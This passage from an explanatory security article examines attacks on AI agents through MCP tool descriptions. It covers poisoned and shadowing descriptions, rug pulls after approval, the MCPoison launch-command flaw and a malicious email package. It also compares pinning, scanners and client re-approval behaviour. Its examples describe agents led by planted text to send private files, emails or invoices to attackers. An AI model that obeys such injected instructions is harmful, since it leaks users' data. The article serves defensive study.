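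Microsoft also wrote in the post that the techniques Invariant Labs disclosed had been "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". The company named no affected organisation and did not say how many cases there were, so it is unclear how many, if any, were thefts rather than tests.

### Why a call's inputs do not reveal the description

Huang and colleagues compared security features in seven clients, including whether users can see a tool call's inputs. This feature is clearly useful, but the inputs show only what the model is about to do, not which text led to it.

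If a client showed the tool's description next to the inputs in the dialog, the user would see the addition tool's request for private files. This would not reveal the fact-of-the-day attack, because the dialog would show the harmless description of the genuine WhatsApp tool.

Users need to see tool descriptions when they connect a server, before those descriptions enter the model's context. Cursor's documentation explains how to see a call's inputs and responses but does not mention showing tool descriptions when users approve a call.

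Users also need some judgement to interpret tool descriptions. OpenAI advises developers to include phrases such as "Use this when..." in them, list cases where the model should not use the tool, and steer it away from built-in tools where appropriate, so honest descriptions will also be full of instructions to the model. An instruction to read an SSH key stands out among these, but an instruction to prefer one email tool over another may not.

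### What repeated requests do to attention

Approval dialogs work best when they are rare enough that people stop to read them. Agents make many calls, most of them harmless, so users learn that the right answer is nearly always yes. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a Cursor user described clicking "Run" dozens of times in one chat. The only alternative was to allow the tool permanently. In July 2026, Cursor's staff confirmed in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* that the prompt's three choices were to run once, allow everywhere, or skip.

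Permanent approval is especially risky with shadowing. People are most likely to grant it to a tool they know and use often, such as the one that sends their email, and an attacker would want to target that same tool. Once the user has allowed the tool everywhere, the redirected email goes out without an approval dialog.

In *Context-Aware MCP Tool Auto-Approval (via Plan Documents)*, even a user who insisted on approving every change by hand complained that this interrupted long tasks. The user proposed reviewing the agent's plan once and letting Cursor approve the calls that followed. However, a plan to email a client may not include the address the model will eventually use, which is what the attacker changes.

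ChatGPT can remember an approval for the rest of a conversation, which is roughly the compromise that the first of these users wanted. OpenAI advises using this only with an application that the user trusts to make further changes unseen. An attacker could exploit the remembered approval with a poisoned tool description that leaves the first email alone and redirects the second.

With Auto-review, Cursor uses a classifier to try to reduce the number of approval prompts without eliminating them. If the classifier catches the dangerous calls, users will see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one. But it may miss the kind of altered inputs that MCPTox found models slow to notice, and Cursor's documentation does not give its error rate.

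Bugs can also increase the number of prompts again. A user of the 11 August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line program reported in *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched* that the program saved approvals but then ignored them, so it asked for approval on every MCP call. Asking again is the safer way to fail, but a user who has already approved the same call several times is unlikely to read the next request closely.

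## Whether an approval still holds after a tool changes

A user who permanently allows a tool approves it as it is at that time. In a rug pull, the server's operator rewrites the tool's description afterward, and a client that does not compare the two versions will apply the old approval to the new text.

Programmers use the term "time of check to time of use" for a general weakness in which a program checks something once and uses it later without checking again, although someone may have changed it in between. Mindgard applies the term to coding agents, where the user decides once to trust a project and the agent relies on that decision in every later session. A client uses a tool description each time it passes the text to the model, so a single approval may cover hundreds of uses.

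### Approving a name or approving a text

Suppose a user connects a remote weather server, reads the one-sentence description of `get_weather` and approves the tool. The client stores the tool's name and a hash of the description. A week later, the server's operator adds a sentence to the description instructing the model to copy the user's latest email into the location field. The client then fetches the tool list again.

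| What the client compares | At approval | A week later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | `get_weather` | `get_weather` | The approval passes, and the model receives the new sentence |
| The hash of the description | 4e1b… | 92d0… | The approval fails, and the client holds the description back until the user has reviewed it |

The hash shows only that the text has changed. To show the user the added sentence, the client also has to keep the old text. The client should pin the whole definition, because each input has its own description. If it hashed only the main description, an attacker could put the new instruction in the description of the location field.

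Approvals often depend on names. *ETDI* gives the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number while its provider changes it to upload financial documents, so nothing triggers a new approval request. According to GitLab's documentation, its own MCP client asks about every tool in each session by default, but users can approve tools in advance by listing their names, or approve "all current and future tools" from a server. *MCP tools in permissions allowlist are still prompting for approval every time* quotes allowlist entries from Cursor's command-line program, which consist of a server's name and either a tool's name or an asterisk for all of the server's tools. A tool with a rewritten description would still match any of these entries.

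### Requests caused by honest updates

The hash of a tool description changes whether a developer corrects a spelling mistake or an attacker adds an instruction, so a client that pins descriptions has to interrupt the user in both cases.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing servers, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. If every modification changed the pinned text, someone with 20 tools would, at that rate, have to review six or seven of them at least once.

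Changes can also be frequent. Kraishan found that 36.4% of servers with more than one version in the official registry had changed their general description. Among servers that had changed anything the registry records, the median gap between changed versions was one day. One server had published 1,159 versions. These figures don't cover tool descriptions, so they are only a rough guide to how often a pinning client would ask for approval again. But they suggest that some users would see many harmless requests before a malicious one.

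### MCP-Scan and mcp-context-protector

Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan on 11 April 2025, ten days after its notification. According to *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the program reads the user's MCP configuration files, connects to each server and retrieves its tool descriptions. It looks for malicious instructions and for descriptions that refer to another server's tools, a sign of shadowing. It also pins each tool by hashing it, so that a later scan can detect a change.

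When first released, MCP-Scan ran only when the user started it, so a changed description could reach the model before the next scan alerted the user. The server in the WhatsApp experiment changed its description on its second launch. If a scan launched such a server for the first time, it would record the harmless description, and the client would receive the malicious one on the next launch.

MCP-Scan also sent tool names and descriptions to Invariant Labs for analysis. The company kept them for research, including research on how they changed over time, and told people who objected not to use the program. Sharing this data would matter most to a company whose internal tools have confidential descriptions. Invariant Labs did not store the contents of tool calls.

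Trail of Bits released its add-on, mcp-context-protector, as a beta on 28 July 2025. The user has to approve the tool descriptions, the descriptions of the tools' inputs, and the server's general instructions to the model. The program stores the approved versions. If one tool's description changes later, the program blocks only that tool. If the general instructions change, it blocks the whole server, since those instructions can affect how the model uses every tool.

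Trail of Bits calls mcp-context-protector's approach "trust-on-first-use" pinning, although the user has to review the first version too. During the review, mcp-context-protector makes hidden terminal control codes visible, and users can have a separate AI filter assess the text. MCP-Scan had by then gained a proxy mode that also checks messages in transit, but users had to start it as a separate process. Once a user has configured mcp-context-protector for a server, it runs whenever the client connects.

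### MCPoison and the changed launch command

In July 2025 researchers at the security company Check Point found the same kind of gap in how Cursor approved local servers. Cursor tied its approval to the server's name in the project's configuration file, so anyone who could edit the file could later change the command that started the server, and Cursor would run the new command without asking (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-54136*). The flaw, which the researchers named MCPoison, did not involve tool descriptions.

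In their demonstration, the attacker adds an entry with a harmless command to a shared code repository. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry. The attacker then keeps the entry's name but replaces the command with one that gives the attacker remote control of the colleague's computer. Cursor runs the new command when the colleague downloads the changes, and again every time they open the project. The attack does not depend on hidden instructions or on a model.

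Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention it, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request. GitHub, acting for Cursor's developer, gave the flaw an official severity score of 7.2 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.8. According to Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval*, the scores differ only because the two organisations disagreed about the privileges an attacker would need.

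The fix compares the content of the configuration entry, which is right for a launch command. But a remote server's entry contains little more than its address, so the operator can rewrite all its tool descriptions without changing the entry. Herkos acknowledges that its scanner, which can detect a description poisoned after approval, would miss the changed command in MCPoison. An attacker who can change the launch command could also remove mcp-context-protector from it. A client therefore needs to check both the command and the descriptions.

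### Changes that a pinned description does not reveal

Pinning does not help if the first version was malicious, as it was in the addition-tool experiments. The user would get a warning only if the attacker later changed the text, even if the change removed the malicious instructions.

Pinning a tool's description also doesn't detect changes to its code. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security found a malicious MCP server in the package postmark-mcp, which copied a legitimate email tool. The Hacker News reports that the first 15 releases were clean, and that version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. Koi Security called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The theft did not require a change to the description, so a client that compared descriptions could have missed it. Staying on an older version of the package would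 have protected existing users until they chose to update.

With a remote server, the user cannot choose the version. OpenAI stores the list of tools when a developer submits an app for ChatGPT, but the calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The developer can change what the server does with the data while the stored description stays the same.

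Comparing a tool's behaviour over time can reveal some of these changes. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that sent tools the same requests at intervals for up to 77 days. A tool that gives recommendations about Amazon's cloud service had a divergence score of 0.10 after one day and the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, although its pinned version had not changed. In a separate test with rug pulls, a check on the tools' behaviour reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But such checks can raise false alarms. A file-listing tool also reached the maximum score, only because something changed on the computer that ran the experiment.

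### Microsoft's invoice tool and the evidence of real attacks

The poisoned invoice tool in Microsoft's post of 30 June 2026 is an example of a rug pull. The person responsible for the service approves the outside server without a separate security review, and a developer later updates it. The tool's name and the summary users see stay the same, but the longer description the agent reads now contains an instruction to attach the unpaid invoices, supposedly for fraud detection.

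Microsoft calls the next phase "silent re-trust". The agent's software loads the new description, and the instruction takes effect immediately unless the company requires a new approval for such changes. The agent later retrieves the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends them to a server the company has already allowed, so none of these steps would necessarily raise an alarm.

An initial security review might not have helped, because the tool's description was still harmless then. Pinning the description would have exposed the update, which a comparison of the tool's name or summary would have missed.

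The finance team example is an illustration of the attack pattern, not a report of a named victim, according to The Hacker News. Microsoft separately states as fact that such techniques were observed in 2026. It says it is not disclosing details of any affected organisation, so there may be unnamed victims. Microsoft also sells the products it recommends against each stage of the attack, which is a reason to want more detail before treating its statement as evidence of widespread theft.

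There is little other evidence of real attacks through tool descriptions. PolicyLayer, a vendor of security controls for agents, wrote that as of April 2026 it had found no confirmed rug pull with named victims. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry for openly malicious tool descriptions and found none. Finding none in a sample of that size suggests that fewer than about 0.03% of servers, or roughly four in 14,353, contain attacks as obvious as the published demonstrations.

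The search could have missed disguised instructions, and it examined public code rather than the descriptions live servers were sending. It also excluded a third of the registry, mostly because those servers had no public code Kraishan could retrieve. An attacker planning a rug pull would have good reason to keep the malicious text out of public code until it was needed.

Kraishan found 370 servers that kept their name in the registry but moved their remote address to a different host. He thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. He recommends that clients store the host's address and tell the user if it changes, and that the registry treat a new host as a change that requires fresh consent.

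### Which clients ask again

No major client appears to document a prompt asking users to approve a tool again when its description changes. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of MCP threats published in March 2026, says that current clients do not alert users to such changes at all. ChatGPT's business workspaces are a partial exception because they hold changes for an administrator to review.

| Client | If the server's configuration entry changes | If a tool's description changes |
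|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspaces | Not applicable to a local launch command, since ChatGPT does not start local servers | Keeps the old version until an administrator publishes the new one |
| Claude Code | Did not ask again, according to Mindgard's February 2026 report | Fetches the new version, with no new approval documented |
| Cursor | Asks again, since version 1.3 | Loads the new version after a restart, with no new approval documented |
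| VS Code | Asks again in most cases | No new approval documented |

These entries come mostly from documentation and staff replies, so a client may have a prompt that its developer has not described. No public test appears to have compared how current versions of these products handle a tool description that changes after approval.

When a server announces a change during an interactive session, Claude Code fetches the new tool list. Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, presents this as a convenience because the user does not have to reconnect. For servers in a project's configuration file, the user approves the server, not the wording of each tool. Claude Desktop also loads new lists automatically, within a few hours or when the user restarts it, according to Zapier.

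*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* notes that MCP's change notification indicates only that a client's copy of the tool list is out of date. The notification does not request consent. In July 2026, the Security Interest Group still had an open agenda item on how the notification should affect an earlier approval.

Cursor caches the tool list but does not pin it. In *MCP server regression*, a 2026 forum thread, users complained that Cursor went on using old tools after a server had changed. Staff replied that Cursor stores the list on purpose but should refresh it when the user reconnects, and that only a full restart was reliable until they fixed the bug. The bug would have delayed a rug pull only until the restart, when Cursor would load the new text. The user who reported it wanted Cursor to "never cache mcp responses" because servers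 can change at any time. That is a reasonable request from someone developing an honest server, but it would also let a malicious description reach the model as quickly as possible.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks users to confirm that they trust a server when they first start it and after its configuration changes. It doesn't ask if they start the server directly from the configuration file. According to VS Code's security guide, servers in a project's configuration can also start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project. VS Code automatically approves calls to a server that runs in its sandbox, so if a tool's description changes there, the user might see neither a new trust prompt nor an approval dialog.

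When an administrator first approves an MCP server in a ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes by the server's developer have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. For Enterprise and Edu customers, ChatGPT shows the differences between the old and new versions and leaves new tools off by default. Invariant Labs proposed a similar approach in April 2025, but with the user making the decision instead of an administrator.

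OpenAI uses a similar method for plugins that it publishes to all users. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that a small change to one tool's description did not appear in ChatGPT, even after the plugin was reinstalled. jbrodriguez was told that OpenAI stores a reviewed version and that even a changed description needs a new submission and review.

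The snapshot causes problems for honest developers and their users. Calls can fail if a server changes in a way that is incompatible with the stored version. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't prompt users to update or tell administrators that a change is waiting. In *MCP App updates / notification*, Shay-NoodleSeed complained that after each new release an app "simply stops working" until users reconnect it, and that many users assume it is broken.
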